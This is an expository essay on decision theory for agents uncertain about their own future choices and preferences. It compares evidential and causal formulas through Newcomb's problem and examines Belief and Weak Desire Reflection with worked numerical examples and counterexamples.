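# Decision theory for agents uncertain about their own future actions and preferences

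## Evidential and causal decision theory, and the probabilities they use

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will result from her choice. It determines which of her available acts is best from how strongly she believes various claims and how much she wants various outcomes. In most everyday choices, her beliefs and desires stay the same while she decides, but sometimes they change. Choosing an act may give her evidence about the circumstances that make it good or bad. She may also expect to learn something later, or to come to want something else, that will change how she sees the choice.

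Philosophers have proposed several principles for agents who are uncertain about their own future actions and preferences. Weak Desire Reflection rules out, roughly, foreseeing that new evidence alone will make one regret a decision. Ratifiability requires that an act still look best once the agent supposes she has chosen it. Deliberational causal decision theory requires the agent to keep deliberating until her beliefs about what she will do stop changing. All of these build on the rival evidential and causal formulas for the value of an act, and on an older principle about how present beliefs should relate to future ones.

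### Credence, utility and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences should obey the laws of probability, so an agent's credences in two incompatible claims should add up to her credence that one or the other holds. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

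The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 for her and failing 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 2 whether or not she passes. She gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should study.

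The student in the example reasons differently. She thinks studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. She mistakenly treats passing as a fixed fact, when studying makes it more likely. Any sound formula for expected utility must therefore let the probabilities depend on the act in some way, and the two main schools of decision theory disagree about how.

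One way uses conditional credence. An agent's credence in X given E, written Cr(X | E), is her credence that X and E are both true divided by her credence in E. Conditionalisation is the rule that when she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in X should equal her old credence in X given E. Suppose the student's flatmate shares her estimates and has credence 0.5 that she will study. His credence that she studies and passes is 0.45, so his credence that she passes given that she studies is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which matches the estimate they share. Before he knows what she is doing, his credence that she will pass is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. It rises to 0.9 if he finds her at her desk and drops to 0.4 if he finds her at the cinema.

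### The two formulas

Evidential decision theory, in the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it, puts the conditional credences straight into the average:

EU(A) = the sum, over outcomes O, of Cr(O | A) × U(O)

In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by conditionalising on the supposition that she performs it and working out how good she would then expect things to be. The best act is the one whose performance would be the best news. This works well for a student deciding whether to study, because the only link between studying and passing is that studying helps.

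But a conditional credence reflects every sort of correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, an act can be evidence of a fact the agent cares about without helping to bring it about.

Causal decision theorists want to count only the help. They start from the causal situations the agent might be in, where a causal situation K is a full specification of how outcomes depend causally on her acts. Within each one they work out the expected utility of the act:

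EU_K(A) = the sum, over outcomes O, of Cr(O | A and K) × U(O)

Then they average across the situations, using the agent's plain credence in each, to get the causal utility of the act:

CU(A) = the sum, over causal situations K, of Cr(K) × EU_K(A)

In the student example, suppose her credence is 0.4 that she would pass whether or not she studied, 0.5 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail regardless. Studying is worth 8, 8 and −2 in these situations, which gives a weighted average of 7. Not studying is worth 10, 0 and 0, which gives 4. These causal expected values equal the evidential ones, as they do in most ordinary choices.

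The weights Cr(K) are not conditional on the act, and this accounts for the whole difference between the two theories. The agent's act does not affect which causal situation K she is in, because K already includes what each of her possible acts would bring about. Raising the weight of a favourable K because act A is a sign of it would credit A with a benefit it does not cause. Within a given K, credences conditional on the act can safely be used, because K already specifies how the act affects the outcome.

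Causal decision theorists differ over what a causal situation is. Some treat it as a list of counterfactuals (statements of what would happen if the agent did this or that), others as a set of laws together with facts about the present state of the world. These differences rarely change a verdict, but it matters a great deal that the formula runs over causal situations and not over just any division of the possibilities. Arntzenius (2008) illustrates this with a baseball bet. Harry's credence that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox is 0.9, and he must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If he divides the possibilities by which team wins, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet is worth −0.7. If he divides them instead into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet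 comes out better by $1 in both cases, whatever his credences, and he backs a team he expects to lose. The second division repeats the student's mistake, because Harry's choice of bet has a large influence on whether his bet wins but none on who wins the game.

### Newcomb's problem

The formulas lead to different choices in a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. The usual version has $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other. Arntzenius uses smaller sums, which make the arithmetic easier. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B, and she keeps what she finds. Box B contains $1. A predictor has already put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both. Mary believes he is right 90% of the time, whichever she chooses, and she values each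 dollar at one unit of utility.

| | Box A is empty | Box A holds $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take box A only | $0 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $1 | $11 |

By the evidential formula, taking box A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box A and gives up the extra dollar. With these stakes, taking box A alone is worth more by this formula whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate.

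A causal decision theorist treats the two possible contents of box A as the causal situations. If the box is empty, taking both boxes gives Mary $1 instead of nothing. If it holds $10, taking both gives her $11 instead of $10. Two-boxing is better by $1 in each situation, so it has the higher causal utility whatever her credences about the contents. If p is her credence that box A holds $10, one-boxing has a causal utility of 10p and two-boxing has a causal utility of 10p + 1.

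The problem's structure also appears in cases that don't require a predictor with far-fetched powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions medical cases in which one underlying condition causes both a pleasant habit and a disease, so the habit is evidence of the disease but does no harm. It also describes two people who think exactly alike and must each decide, in isolation, whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but cooperating would give each of them excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too.

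In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) says one-boxing comes from an irrational policy of "managing the news" about matters the agent can't control. Stalnaker (1980) made much the same point in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He argued that a two-boxer who wins only the small prize has no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds that the opaque box held the money, not whether it did.

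One-boxers answer that they tend to leave with $10 and two-boxers with $1, as everyone can foresee. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Arntzenius adds a case in which the evidential theorist predictably ends up poorer. Mary now bets on a long run of Yankees games on Harry's terms, and before each bet a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. When told she will win, she compares $1 from the Yankees bet with $2 from the Red Sox bet and backs the Red Sox. When told she will lose, she compares a $2 loss on the Yankees bet with a $1 loss on the Red Sox bet and again backs the Red Sox. Since the Yankees win nine games in ten, she loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game.

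In this example, Arntzenius has to assume that the causal theorist has no credences about which bet he will place. If he knew that he always backs the Yankees, he could infer from "you will win" that the Yankees will win, and from "you will lose" that they will not, and he could do better still by acting on this. So even here, an agent's beliefs about what she will choose affect what she should do. The example answers the original argument from riches only by showing that followers of either theory can predictably end up richer, depending on the case. It does not show that two-boxing is right, and some philosophers still defend one-boxing.

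### Belief Reflection

Both formulas use the credences the agent has now. If she expects to learn more, it is natural to ask how her present credences should relate to the ones she will have afterwards. Bas van Fraassen's answer, in the form that Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection, is that her present credence in any claim should equal her present expectation of her later credence in it. With 1 for the earlier time, 2 for the later, and E₁ for the expected value as she reckons it at the earlier time:

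Cr₁(X) = E₁(Cr₂(X))

The principle allows her to expect her credence to change, but not to expect it to move, on average, in a particular direction. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, compares an agent who violates the principle to a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%. The evening forecast is already flawed, because by the forecaster's own procedures every possible batch of overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning.

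An agent who is sure she will conditionalise satisfies the principle automatically. Suppose exactly one of the claims E₁ to Eₙ is true, and she will learn which. If she learns Eᵢ, her later credence in X will be Cr(X | Eᵢ), and her present credence that she will learn Eᵢ is Cr(Eᵢ). Her expected later credence is therefore the sum of Cr(Eᵢ) × Cr(X | Eᵢ) over all the Eᵢ. Each term equals her present credence that X and Eᵢ are both true, and since exactly one Eᵢ is true, the terms add up to Cr(X), her present credence in X. The flatmate, for example, expects to end up at 0.9 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the average is 0.65, the credence he started with.

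The proof assumes that the agent is certain both that she will conditionalise and that what she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs (2009) makes these assumptions explicit in *Distorted Reflection* and collects the standard examples of how the principle can fail when either is false. Someone about to take a drug that will make her 99% confident that she can fly by flapping her arms should not be 99% confident of it now. Someone eating spaghetti tonight, who knows that she will eventually forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, should not now lower her credence that she is having spaghetti tonight to 0.1.

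Arntzenius describes a stranger case. A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, monks will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she is certain of her route while she is on the path, but she knows that her credence in it will drop to one half when she arrives. Nobody will have altered her memories, but she will no longer be able to rule out that the monks did.

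Briggs responds to such cases by restricting the principle to agents who meet the two conditions. Van Fraassen prefers to keep it unrestricted and to deny that what a drugged or incapacitated person seems to believe counts as her opinion in the relevant sense. The restriction seems more straightforward, and it fits the case of the forgotten spaghetti better, since people who have forgotten a dinner still have opinions about it. Philosophers still disagree about agents who are unsure of their own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, argue that some of these agents might violate the principle without being irrational, though they agree that it always holds under standard conditionalisation.

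### When the choice changes the evaluation

Belief Reflection concerns credences in claims about the world. It does not by itself guarantee that the value an agent assigns to an act will stay the same, even on average. Decisions add a further complication, because the agent also learns about her own choice. Suppose Mary begins with a credence of 0.5 that the $10 is in box A. Two-boxing then has a causal utility of 6 and one-boxing 5. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she has strong evidence that box A is empty, so her credence that it holds the $10 falls to 0.1 and the causal utilities fall to 2 and 1. She now expects to do much worse, but two-boxing still ranks higher, so she has no reason to reconsider.

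In some problems, unlike Mary's, deciding on an act is evidence that a different act would have been better, and sometimes this is true of every available act. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow helps explain why by distinguishing two kinds of news an act can give. One is news that the world is good, which is no reason to perform the act. The other is news about whether the act itself can make the world better. Orthodox causal decision theorists set both aside. Outside evidence that arrives before or after the decision raises a similar difficulty, since an agent may be able to foresee that it will reverse her preference between two acts whichever way it turns out. In all these cases, she has more than one evaluation of the same act and has to work out which to act on, when the act or evidence still to come will change her evaluation.

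## Weak Desire Reflection: the principle and the argument for it

Arntzenius approaches the problem of shifting evaluations through regret. Edith Piaf sang that she regretted nothing, and Arntzenius thinks a rational person should at least never be able to foresee regretting what she decides. He calls this Piaf's maxim. To make it precise, he replaces the credences in Belief Reflection with desirabilities.

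### The principle and its weak form

Let Des₁(X) be how strongly an agent wants X to be true at an earlier time, all things considered, and Des₂(X) how strongly she wants it at a later time. Desire Reflection is the demand that

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Suppose a picnic tomorrow is worth 10 to an agent if it stays dry and −2 if it rains, and she thinks each equally likely. She now values the picnic at 4. A perfectly reliable forecast tonight will change that value to 10 or −2, which average to 4, so she satisfies the principle. Desire Reflection also allows her tastes to change, as long as her current desires about tomorrow already account for the change. It doesn't specify which formula gives the desirability of an act. Evidential and causal decision theorists each have one, so the principle can be used to test both.

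Arntzenius relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalising on evidence should not by itself produce a violation of the full principle. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2011) states the weak principle as a conditional: if an agent's later desires come from her earlier ones by conditionalising on evidence she acquired in between, her earlier desires should equal her expectation of the later ones. The weak principle therefore applies to an agent who keeps the same basic utilities and learns something, but not to one who takes a drug, forgets things or comes to care about different things.

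Both versions compare desirabilities at two different times, and such comparisons may not make sense. Desirability scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so multiplying every desirability by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the agent's preferences. If today's scale and tomorrow's are independent, there may be no fact about whether she wants X equally on both days. One could reply that the two days share a scale because the desirability of a complete possible world never changes. Arntzenius takes no side, and reads Desire Reflection as requiring only that some permissible choice of scales makes the equation true for every pair of times.

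On this reading, a shift in the numbers alone may be consistent with the principle, but a reversal of preference that the agent can foresee with certainty always violates it. Suppose she prefers A to B now and is sure that she will prefer B to A later, whatever she learns. Every permissible scale for the later time gives B a higher number than A, so B also has the higher expected number, and no rescaling can reconcile this with her present preference for A.

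### The money pump

Arntzenius's first argument for the principle is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts willingly and that leaves her where she began but with less money. A customer gets orange juice from a stand every morning unless she changes the order. Today she would rather have coffee the day after tomorrow, and she thinks the difference is worth 10 cents. She knows that tomorrow she will prefer juice for that same morning, also by 10 cents. The merchant can charge her 10 cents today to switch the order to coffee and 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back. She gets the juice she would have had anyway and has lost 20 cents.

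Van Fraassen argued for Belief Reflection in a similar way. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on Reflection*, describe his argument as a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. They add that Christensen and others attacked the principle because they found its consequences unpalatable.

Arntzenius admits that a customer with foresight can avoid the money pump. She can see today that she will pay to switch back tomorrow, so she keeps her 10 cents and leaves the order unchanged. He still finds something deeply worrying about her preferences, and he compares them with intransitive ones. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led to pay to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can turn down the first, but Arntzenius does not think this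 makes her preferences acceptable.

Without the guaranteed loss, the argument is an analogy, and it will persuade only people who already find the foreseen switch disturbing. It also supports the full principle more than the weak one, because the customer in the story learns nothing overnight, and if she is simply fickle, Weak Desire Reflection does not apply to her.

### The better-informed friend

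The second argument is aimed at the weak principle directly. It has four steps:

1. A friend starts out with the same credences and the same utilities as the agent, and then learns something the agent does not know. The friend may not pass on the information but may advise the agent how to act.
2. The agent should follow this advice.
3. The agent's future self, if she differs from the agent only in having conditionalised on new information, is in the same position as the friend.
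4. So the agent should trust her future self's assessment of the desirability of her acts. As she doesn't yet know what that assessment will be, her present desirabilities should equal her expectation of the future ones.

The third step explains why Arntzenius restricts the principle to changes that come from evidence. A future self who is drugged, or who wants different things, is not like a friend with the same utilities and better information, so the agent lacks that reason to follow her advice.

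Advice cannot fully support the fourth step, because a friend who recommends an act only ranks it above the others, while the conclusion concerns the exact numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Preference Reflection* (2021) draws a more modest principle from the same thought: if an agent prefers A to B conditional on each possible answer to some question, she should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Weak Desire Reflection implies this principle for an agent who will learn the answer by conditionalising, because if A is better than B after every answer, it is also better on average. The reverse does not hold, since the modest principle doesn't cover cases where her preference between A and B depends on the answer.

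The modest principle is enough in Newcomb's problem. A friend who has looked inside box A will tell Mary to take both boxes, whether the box contains $10 or nothing. Ordinarily a friend's advice also reveals something about what she has seen, but here Mary could have predicted it. She therefore doesn't need an actual friend, as Schwarz points out, and can act on the advice without receiving it.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing on related grounds. They reject the usual premise that an agent should always choose an act that does better in every causal situation, because they think it has counterexamples. They replace it with a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value, which is roughly the value an act has in light of all the facts. Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, denies that any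 act is right in that objective sense. This reply does not address the case of the friend who knows only what is in one box, so an evidentialist still has to explain why Mary should ignore her. One possible answer is that the argument proves too much. J. Robert G. Williams observes in the blog post *Regrets?* (2009) that it sounds just as good when applied to hopes, which can reasonably violate the principle.

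### Evidential decision theory violates the principle

To show the violation, Arntzenius adds a delay to Mary's problem. She types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it, opens the boxes and pays her. In between, Mary sees what the boxes contain. She is certain about what she sees, but she doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed. By the evidential formula, her two possible choices have these values:

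| | Box A only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the contents | 9 | 2 |
| After she sees that box A is empty | 0 | 1 |
| After she sees $10 in box A | 10 | 11 |

Mary wants to take only box A, but she knows that within the hour she will want to have taken both boxes, whichever of the two things she sees. In that time she only conditionalises on what she sees, so she violates Weak Desire Reflection. Because the reversal is certain, no choice of scales can remove the violation.

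Mary's memory is shaky so that her conditional credences are defined. If she were certain that she had typed "box A only", her credence in having taken both would be 0, and a credence conditional on a claim with credence 0 is undefined under the usual definition. But memory loss can make reflection principles fail whether or not the agent follows evidential decision theory. Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, proves a generalised form of Belief Reflection for agents who conditionalise, always know what time it is and have perfect recall, and a forgetful Mary doesn't meet the last condition. Arntzenius answers that the example doesn't need the forgetting. Mary could be unsure of her choice at both times and learn only the contents of the boxes in between. Or the choice could belong to Rosie, who shares a bank account with Mary. Mary then cares what Rosie does, doesn't know what she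 did, and at some point sees inside the boxes.

Some evidentialists might object that an act already performed has no expected utility. Arntzenius replies that Mary still has credences and utilities after she has typed her choice, so the formula still yields a number, even if one prefers to call it the value of news about her act. He adds that other cases produce the same reversal for future acts. He doesn't use one here because evidential and causal theorists would agree on taking both boxes if Mary could still choose after seeing the contents.

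A future choice does show what the reversal can cost. Schwarz describes an agent who registers a choice, learns the answer to a question and may then revise the choice for a small fee. Put Mary in that position with a fee of 50 cents, and let the predictor have forecast, with 90% reliability, which boxes she finally takes. Before she sees anything, she values three plans as follows:

- choosing box A and sticking to it: 9
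- choosing both boxes from the start: 2
- choosing box A and then paying to switch: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 10.50 = 1.50

She much prefers the first plan but can't carry it out, because once she has seen the contents she will gladly pay 50 cents to gain a dollar. Starting with box A therefore leads her to the plan she likes least. If she foresees this, she takes both boxes from the start and saves the fee. Like the juice drinker, she escapes the pump by giving up a plan she prefers because she knows her later self won't follow it.

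### Why the expectation comes out wrong

The cause is in the conditional credences that the evidential formula uses. Suppose Mary is going to learn exactly one of the claims I₁ to Iₙ. Her present expectation of her later credence in an outcome O given an act A is

the sum, over the claims Iₖ, of Cr(Iₖ) × Cr(O | A and Iₖ)

Her present credence in O given A is

the sum, over the claims Iₖ, of Cr(Iₖ | A) × Cr(O | A and Iₖ)

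The two sums differ only in their weights. The first uses her unconditional credence that she will learn each claim, and the second uses her credence that she will learn it given that she performs A. If performing A is no evidence about what she will learn, the weights are the same and the evidential theorist also satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. In Newcomb's problem, the act is strong evidence about what she will see, so the weights differ.

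Suppose Mary gives each choice a credence of 0.5. She has credence 0.5 that she will see $10 in box A. Her present credence that she gets $11, given that she takes both boxes, is 0.1. After she looks in box A, this conditional credence will be either 1 or 0. She thinks these are equally likely, so its expected value is 0.5. If we apply the same reasoning to the whole formula, the expected later value is 6 for taking both boxes and 5 for taking only box A, while their present values are 2 and 9 respectively.

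The mismatch is largest for the act she does not expect to perform. If she is almost sure that she will take only box A, the expected later value of taking only box A is about 9, the same as its present value. But the expected later value of taking both boxes is about 10, while its present value is 2. If she is almost sure that she will take both boxes, the expected later value of taking both is about 2, the same as its present value, but the expected later value of taking only box A is about 1, while its present value is 9.

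Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, thinks the principle is at fault. Van Fraassen originally stated Belief Reflection in a conditional form, as the principle that an agent's credence in a claim, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be x, should be x. For credences, this implies the version that Arntzenius uses. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) gives the derivation, in which the present credence must be an average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

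With evidential desirability, the conditional form of Desire Reflection does not imply the averaged form. Mary satisfies the conditional form. If she supposes that she will later value two-boxing at 11, she is supposing that box A holds $10, and taking both boxes when box A holds $10 is already worth 11 to her. Arntzenius's equation requires her to average 11 and 1 using her unconditional credences about the contents. The evidential formula weights them by 0.1 and 0.9, her credences given that she takes both boxes, which gives 2. Schwarz concludes that rationality requires only the conditional form, and that an agent may rationally do something she is certain she will later hope she had not done.

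So Mary has made no arithmetical mistake, and her attitudes satisfy a respectable reflection principle. The case counts against evidential decision theory only if one accepts the friend argument. That argument gives a reason to weight the friend's possible verdicts by the unconditional probability that the friend has seen each thing, rather than by the probability conditional on Mary's act.

### Why causal decision theory satisfies it

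A causal decision theorist weights causal situations by her plain credences, so the proof is short. Suppose first that each act A and causal situation K together fully determine the outcome. The value of A within K is then the utility of that outcome. Evidence can change the agent's credences in the causal situations, but not these values. By Belief Reflection, her expected later credence in each K equals her present credence in it. Her expected later causal utility for A therefore averages the same values with the same weights, so it equals her present causal utility for A.

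If Mary's credence that box A holds $10 is 0.5, one-boxing has a causal utility of 5 and two-boxing 6. After she looks, these utilities will be either 0 and 1 or 10 and 11, which average to 5 and 6.

Arntzenius takes this as a reason to divide the possibilities finely enough that act and situation together always determine the outcome. If the world is indeterministic, the act and the facts about the world at that time may not determine the outcome. In that case, he lets each K consist of facts about the world up to the time of the act, and requires that K and the act together determine the chance of each outcome. The agent knows these chances and is certain that no further fact about the world before the act would change them.

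The proof then needs the Principal Principle, which says that a rational agent's credences should match what she takes the chances to be. Let I be any piece of evidence about the world before the act. The chance of O given A, K and I is the same as its chance given A and K alone. By the Principal Principle, the same is true of her credences:

Cr(O | A and K and I) = Cr(O | A and K)

Evidence of this sort can change only her credences across the causal situations, not the expected utility of an act within one, so Belief Reflection gives the result as before.

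The restriction to evidence about the time before the act is essential. Suppose the student's passing really is a matter of chance, with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she doesn't. With a single causal situation that specifies these chances, studying is still worth 7 and not studying 4. Now suppose an infallible oracle tells her the result before she decides. If she hears that she will pass, studying is worth 8 and not studying 10. If she hears that she will fail, they are worth −2 and 0. Not studying looks better either way, so with causal situations this coarse, a causal decision theorist can violate Weak Desire Reflection just as Mary does.

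Finer causal situations prevent this. In the earlier example, the student has credence 0.4 that she will pass regardless, 0.5 that she will pass only by studying, and 0.1 that she will fail regardless. If she thinks it 50% likely in each situation that she will study, her credence that the oracle will announce a pass is 0.65. After a pass is announced, studying is worth 8 and not studying about 6.15, because she may be in the situation where she passes only by studying. After a fail is announced, studying is worth about 5.14 and not studying 0, because there is a good chance that she will fail only because she does not study. The weighted averages are 7 for studying and 4 for not studying, the values she started with, and studying is better after either announcement.

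This solution has a drawback in a chancy world, since it assumes that there is a fact about whether she would have passed had she studied, even when nothing about the world at the time settles it. Arntzenius allows that one can include such facts in the situations by convention. Philosophers who deny that such facts exist can use only the version restricted to evidence about the past.

### Imaging and other formulas

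Joyce instead defines causal utility with a procedure called imaging. To image on an act, the agent supposes that she performs it and adjusts her credences to fit in the most plausible way. She moves her credence in each possible world where she does not perform the act to the closest worlds where she does. If several worlds are equally close, a further rule determines how the credence is divided among them.

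Mary's case illustrates the difference between imaging and conditionalising. Suppose again that she gives each choice a credence of 0.5. When she images on taking only box A, her credence in the world where she takes both boxes and box A is empty moves to the world where she takes only box A and box A is still empty. Her credence that box A holds $10 stays at 0.5, so one-boxing is worth 5. When she conditionalises on taking only box A, she discards the worlds where she takes both. Her credence that box A holds $10 rises to 0.9, so one-boxing is worth 9.

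Arntzenius shows that Joyce's version also satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, provided that the rule for moving credence between worlds does not change when the agent learns something. Each world then contributes a fixed value to the act, the average utility of the worlds that receive its credence. Evidence can change only the agent's credences in the worlds, so Weak Desire Reflection follows from Belief Reflection. The proof would fail if new information could also change which worlds count as closest or how the credence is shared among them. Arntzenius treats this as a reason to hold the rule fixed. As with the fine-grained causal situations, he uses Weak Desire Reflection both to defend causal decision theory and to decide how to formulate it.

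These proofs all rely on each theory giving an act a value in each possible situation that doesn't depend on the agent's credences, and then averaging those values using plain credences. *Aptness and means-end coherence* (Williams 2022) reports that Andrew Bacon showed Jeffrey's evidential decision theory can't be written in this form. It also reports a more general result, which Bacon credits to Zhang, that within a very broad class the theories that can be written in this form are exactly the causal decision theories, in a certain generalised sense.

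The generalised sense is wide enough to include a decision theory with an evidential flavour. Williams notes that one could define an act's value by what happens if the agent performs it, instead of by what would happen if she did, and still average fixed values. Such a theory should also pass Arntzenius's test, so the test rules out Jeffrey's formula but not every alternative to causal decision theory.

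Satisfying Weak Desire Reflection is also not enough to make a theory good. Leonard Savage's older decision theory averages over "situations" using plain credences and puts no limits on what a situation can be. It satisfies Weak Desire Reflection even when Harry divides the possibilities into winning and losing his bet and so backs a team he expects to lose. Arntzenius therefore adds a separate requirement that in normal circumstances the situations should not be correlated with the agent's acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where he thinks the contents of box A are the right situations to use even though they are correlated with Mary's choice.

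### Expected value and foreseeable regret

Arntzenius introduces Desire Reflection as an instance of Piaf's maxim, but Joyce accepts Weak Desire Reflection and rejects the maxim. He imagines someone about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot pepper, when an expert tells her that she will deeply regret it. Both the principle and the maxim correctly imply that she should put the pepper down. In Joyce's view, though, eating it is a mistake because the expert's warning lowers her present expected utility for eating it. Foreseen regret that did not lower it would give her no reason to choose differently.

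An agent who satisfies Weak Desire Reflection can still feel such regret. Suppose an infallible predictor has put $10 in whichever of two boxes he expected Mary to leave behind, and she thinks she is equally likely to take either. Each box now has a causal utility of 5. Once she has decided on the left box, she will be sure that the money is in the right one, so the left will be worth 0 and the right 10. If she decides on the right box, the values will be reversed. Each box's expected later value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, as the principle requires, yet she is certain to wish she had chosen the other box.

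## Counterexamples to Weak Desire Reflection

One-boxers can accept that Mary will foreseeably change her mind in Newcomb's problem but deny that this makes her irrational. To support that reply, they need a case in which an agent's evaluation foreseeably reverses even though everyone agrees she chose well. Schwarz offers such a case that involves no predictor.

### The lottery

Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Even without one, she has a 0.01% chance, because the organisers might make an administrative error. Buying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and not buying has an expected value of 0.0001 × $1,000 = $0.10, so she should obviously buy.

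Later, Mary has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, or never knew because she left the purchase to someone else. She now learns whether she won. If she won, then under the evidential formula, having bought is worth $999 and not having bought is worth $1,000, because she has the prize in either case and the ticket cost $1. If she lost, the values are −$1 and $0. Either way, she hopes she did not buy the ticket, and she could have foreseen this when she decided to buy it.

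Her evidential desirabilities violate Weak Desire Reflection by a wide margin. If she is confident that she will buy, her credence that she will win is about 0.5, so her expected later value for not buying is about $500, but she now values not buying at 10 cents. Schwarz can find no mistake in her reasoning or her decision, so he gives up the averaged form of Desire Reflection and keeps only the conditional one.

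With D₁ and D₂ for her earlier and later desirabilities, the conditional form reads:

D₁(A given that D₂(A) = x) = x

Mary satisfies it, because she will later value not buying at $1,000 only if she wins, and winning without having bought a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her. Schwarz also sketches a proof that this form follows from the conditional form of Belief Reflection, for an agent whose desires change only in response to evidence. Suppose that A will later be worth x to the agent, and let E be the claim that some piece of evidence that would make A worth x to her is true. She will later be certain of E, so by Belief Reflection she should be certain of it now, on the same supposition. Given E, A is already worth x to her.

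The averaged form fails for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Mary's credence that she will win is about 0.5, but only 0.0001 given that she doesn't buy.

A causal decision theorist can avoid the reversal. Suppose, for simplicity, that an error that would give Mary the prize without a ticket would never cost her the prize if she had one. There are then three causal situations:

| Causal situation | Credence | Buy | Don't buy |
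|---|---|---|---|
| She wins with or without a ticket | 0.0001 | $999 | $1,000 |
| She wins only with a ticket | 0.4999 | $999 | $0 |
| She loses with or without a ticket | 0.5 | −$1 | $0 |

The causal utilities are still $499 for buying and 10 cents for not buying. Suppose that after the draw she thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't buy. If she learns that she won, her credence that she needed a ticket to win rises to 0.9996, so having bought is worth $999 and not having bought about 40 cents. If she learns that she lost, there is a one-in-three chance that she lost only because she had no ticket, so having bought is worth about $332 and not having bought $0. Whichever result she learns, she hopes that she bought the ticket. Weighted by the probabilities of the two results, these values still average $499 and 10 cents.

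She would regret the purchase only if she lost and was more than about 99.9% sure that she had bought a ticket. Regret seems appropriate in that case. She cannot foresee it with certainty, because she would still be glad of the ticket if she won.

As in the student's case, this solution assumes there is a fact about what would have happened, here whether a ticket would have won. Philosophers who deny that there is such a fact when the draw is chancy are left with Arntzenius's restricted version of the principle, which covers only evidence about the time before the act and so excludes the result of a later draw.

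With that restriction, the lottery is no longer a counterexample, but Newcomb's problem still counts against the evidential theorist because the predictor fills box A before Mary chooses. So Schwarz has refuted the principle only in its unrestricted form. But the restriction needs a justification, and the appeal to a better-informed friend doesn't provide one, because a friend who somehow knew the result of the draw would be better informed too.

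### Hopes and choices

In *Regrets?*, Williams asks why the desires that guide action should obey a reflection principle when other attitudes needn't. Suppose someone faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and can't remember what she chose. She cares only about money, so she hopes that she took one box, since one-boxers usually end up with more money. Before she finds out what she chose, she will learn what the boxes contained. Whatever she learns, she will then hope that she took both.

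Williams thinks that hope does work like this and that it would be pointless to deny it. He accepts that causal decision theory describes another attitude that does satisfy the principle, but he finds no reason to think that this attitude, rather than hope, should determine what people do. He wonders whether plans for action have to be coherent over time in a way that wishes do not.

This suggestion has some merit. Nobody has to carry out a hope, whereas an agent who foresees that her preferences will reverse may be unable to carry out the plan she likes best. But an evidential theorist can treat this as a practical problem, like a weak will, and plan around it. It does not show that the agent's original preference was irrational.

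Simpson's paradox makes the difference between hoping and choosing clearer, and Ahmed uses it to construct another counterexample to reflection for news value. In the paradox, a trend holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose, for example, that mild cases of a disease recover 90% of the time with a drug and 80% without it, and severe cases recover 40% of the time with it and 30% without it. The doctors give the drug mostly to the sickest patients, so nine in ten treated patients are severe cases and nine in ten untreated patients are mild. Overall, 45% of treated patients recover, compared with 75% of untreated ones.

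A woman who doesn't know how ill her father is should hope that he did not get the drug. But if she learned whether his case was mild or severe, she would hope that he did, whichever it was. Her hopes are reasonable, yet they violate the averaged principle. The doctor should still prescribe the drug, because it improves her father's chances however ill he is.

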